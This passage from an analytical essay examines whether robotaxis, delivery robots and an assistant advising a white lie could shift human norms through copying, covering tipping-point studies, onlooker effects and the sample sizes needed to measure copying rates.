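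A survey of average attitudes would not reveal which kind of crowd is at the kerb. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them do when it is just above.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar jump among real people. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups and repeatedly paired them to name a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added accomplices who always used a different one. In the five groups where accomplices made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new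 name at the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra accomplice was enough to make most of the others switch.

A fleet resembles these accomplices, because its cars keep doing the same thing whatever everyone else does. But participants in the experiment lost money whenever they didn't match their partner. A driver who stops while others roll loses three seconds, and perhaps annoys the person behind her, so she has much less reason to do what others do. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that 25 per cent is not a universal value. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed simulations and studies of real groups and found tipping points from 10 to 43 per cent, while some groups never tipped.

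If stopping at stop lines has a tipping point, the average effect of a deviation is a poor guide to the effect of any one deviation. A fleet that makes up 3 per cent of traffic might roll through every stop line without changing what anyone else does, but the same software could overturn the norm once the fleet had grown to 25 per cent. Other companies' cars count towards that share if they also roll through. An engineer would therefore need to know what share of traffic rolls through at each junction, as well as how many people see each roll.

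Once a norm has changed, it may be hard to restore. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, studied groups of AI agents that agreed on words. With one model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could move a group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. The agents were language models, so the figures don't carry over to drivers. But if human norms can also be much harder to shift back, a company could not count on undoing its influence with a software update.

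### Onlookers who are not independent

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points out that people often need to see several others adopt a norm before they adopt it themselves. Everall and colleagues found that the number of exposures was by far the most reliable predictor of whether people would change. A driver might therefore ignore the first four robotaxis she sees make a rolling stop and copy the fifth. Experiments that show each person a single deviation would produce an estimate of q close to zero and miss the effect of a whole fleet.

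It is unclear whether five cars running the same software should count as five examples or one, since they all reflect a single decision by one company. A driver who knows this learns little more from the fifth car than from the first, but one who doesn't may think that five drivers have independently decided the rule is pointless. Han and colleagues note that models of mixed populations usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together.

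Onlookers also influence each other. If each of five pedestrians has an independent 2 per cent chance of following a robot, the chance that at least one follows is 9.6 per cent. If they always move together, the chance that all five follow is 2 per cent. Both cases average 0.1 followers, so the formula gives the same answer. But a q measured on people standing alone may not apply to a crowd, where the first follower may draw in the rest.

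### The robot at the red light

When the delivery robot crosses on red, it delivers slightly sooner, but a pedestrian who follows it could die. A copied crossing may therefore do thousands of times as much harm as the robot's crossing does good, so even rare copying can make waiting the better choice.

The amount of copying to expect depends on who is at the kerb and why they might follow the robot. The crossing studies suggest that copying could be low both in Strasbourg, where most people already cross on red, and in Nagoya, where people are less willing to follow a rule-breaker. Onward copying is probably rare if pedestrians follow the robot only because they think the road is clear, and more common if they conclude that the norm has changed.

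Someone who thinks adults are solely responsible for choosing to copy the robot can also use the calculation, by leaving informed adults out of n and counting only children and others who can't judge the danger. Then n would usually be zero on an industrial estate at night, so the robot could use a safe gap, but n could be twenty outside a primary school.

The baseline depends on the choice being made. A company choosing between two versions of its software should compare the robot that crosses on red with the robot that waits. A city choosing between robots and human couriers should find out how often the couriers cross on red. If the alternative is a van, the city also has to count the van's risks to pedestrians.

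### The advised lie

Only one user sees the assistant's advice to praise a bad dinner. If she follows it, her lie is the direct effect of the advice. The copies are any further lies she tells without asking the assistant, and any lies other people tell after watching her.

Other people probably rarely copy a white lie from the user, because the lie works only if the person who hears it doesn't recognise it. The cook thinks the praise is sincere, so she learns nothing about lying. The user's husband, who saw her push the food around her plate, might learn something, but he has probably told similar lies already.

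Adding up the copies with the formula doesn't settle the earlier disagreement about whether more tactful lying would be bad. If such lies do more good than harm, copying counts in favour of the advice.

### What would change the answer

Visibility changes n. A car that rolls through a deserted junction has no onlookers, so nobody can copy it. But if a passenger films the roll and posts it, n could rise from 5 to 500,000. In Goel and colleagues' data, the largest chains spread mostly through many people picking something up directly from one widely followed account, rather than from friend to friend. Each viewer is probably less likely to copy a video than a car in front of her, but if one in 10,000 did, a single roll would lead to 50 copied ones before any onward copying.

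A young audience probably raises q, since the experiments with lines and boxes suggest that children follow robots more readily than adults do. Each copied act is also likely to do more harm, because children are worse at judging traffic. These two increases multiply, so if children were three times as likely as adults to follow the robot and four times as likely to come to harm when they did, replacing the adults at the kerb with children would multiply the expected harm by twelve.

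A stated reason, such as the urgent medicine in the earlier example, can lower q if the reason clearly doesn't apply to the people who hear it. Nobody has tested how well this works on pedestrians.

A signal that marks an exception, such as an ambulance's siren, has the same effect without requiring onlookers to listen to an explanation. If a flashing medical sign cut q from 0.02 to 0.002, the break-even ratio would rise from 8 to 80. But robots would have to keep the sign off during ordinary deliveries, such as pizza, or pedestrians would soon stop treating it as the mark of an exception.

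The least known of the three inputs is q. Cameras can count n, and the online chains give a rough idea of r. But the pedestrian studies measured how people follow other people, and the driving studies mostly measured following distance. None shows how much more likely a person is to break a rule after seeing a machine break it. It is also unknown whether people who copy a machine do so once or form a habit, which made a hundredfold difference in the fleet example.

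Measuring q would take a very large study, because even a small effect could be important. Suppose 45 per cent of drivers already roll through stop signs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of 2 percentage points, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 10,000 drivers who had seen a robotaxi roll through and 10,000 who had not. To detect an increase of 0.2 points, they would need about a million in each group. Red lights would be easier to study, because so few drivers run them that a small increase stands out. At the Colorado rate of 1.7 per cent, researchers would need about 1,000 drivers in each group to detect a 2-point increase, and about 69,000 to detect one of 0.2 points.
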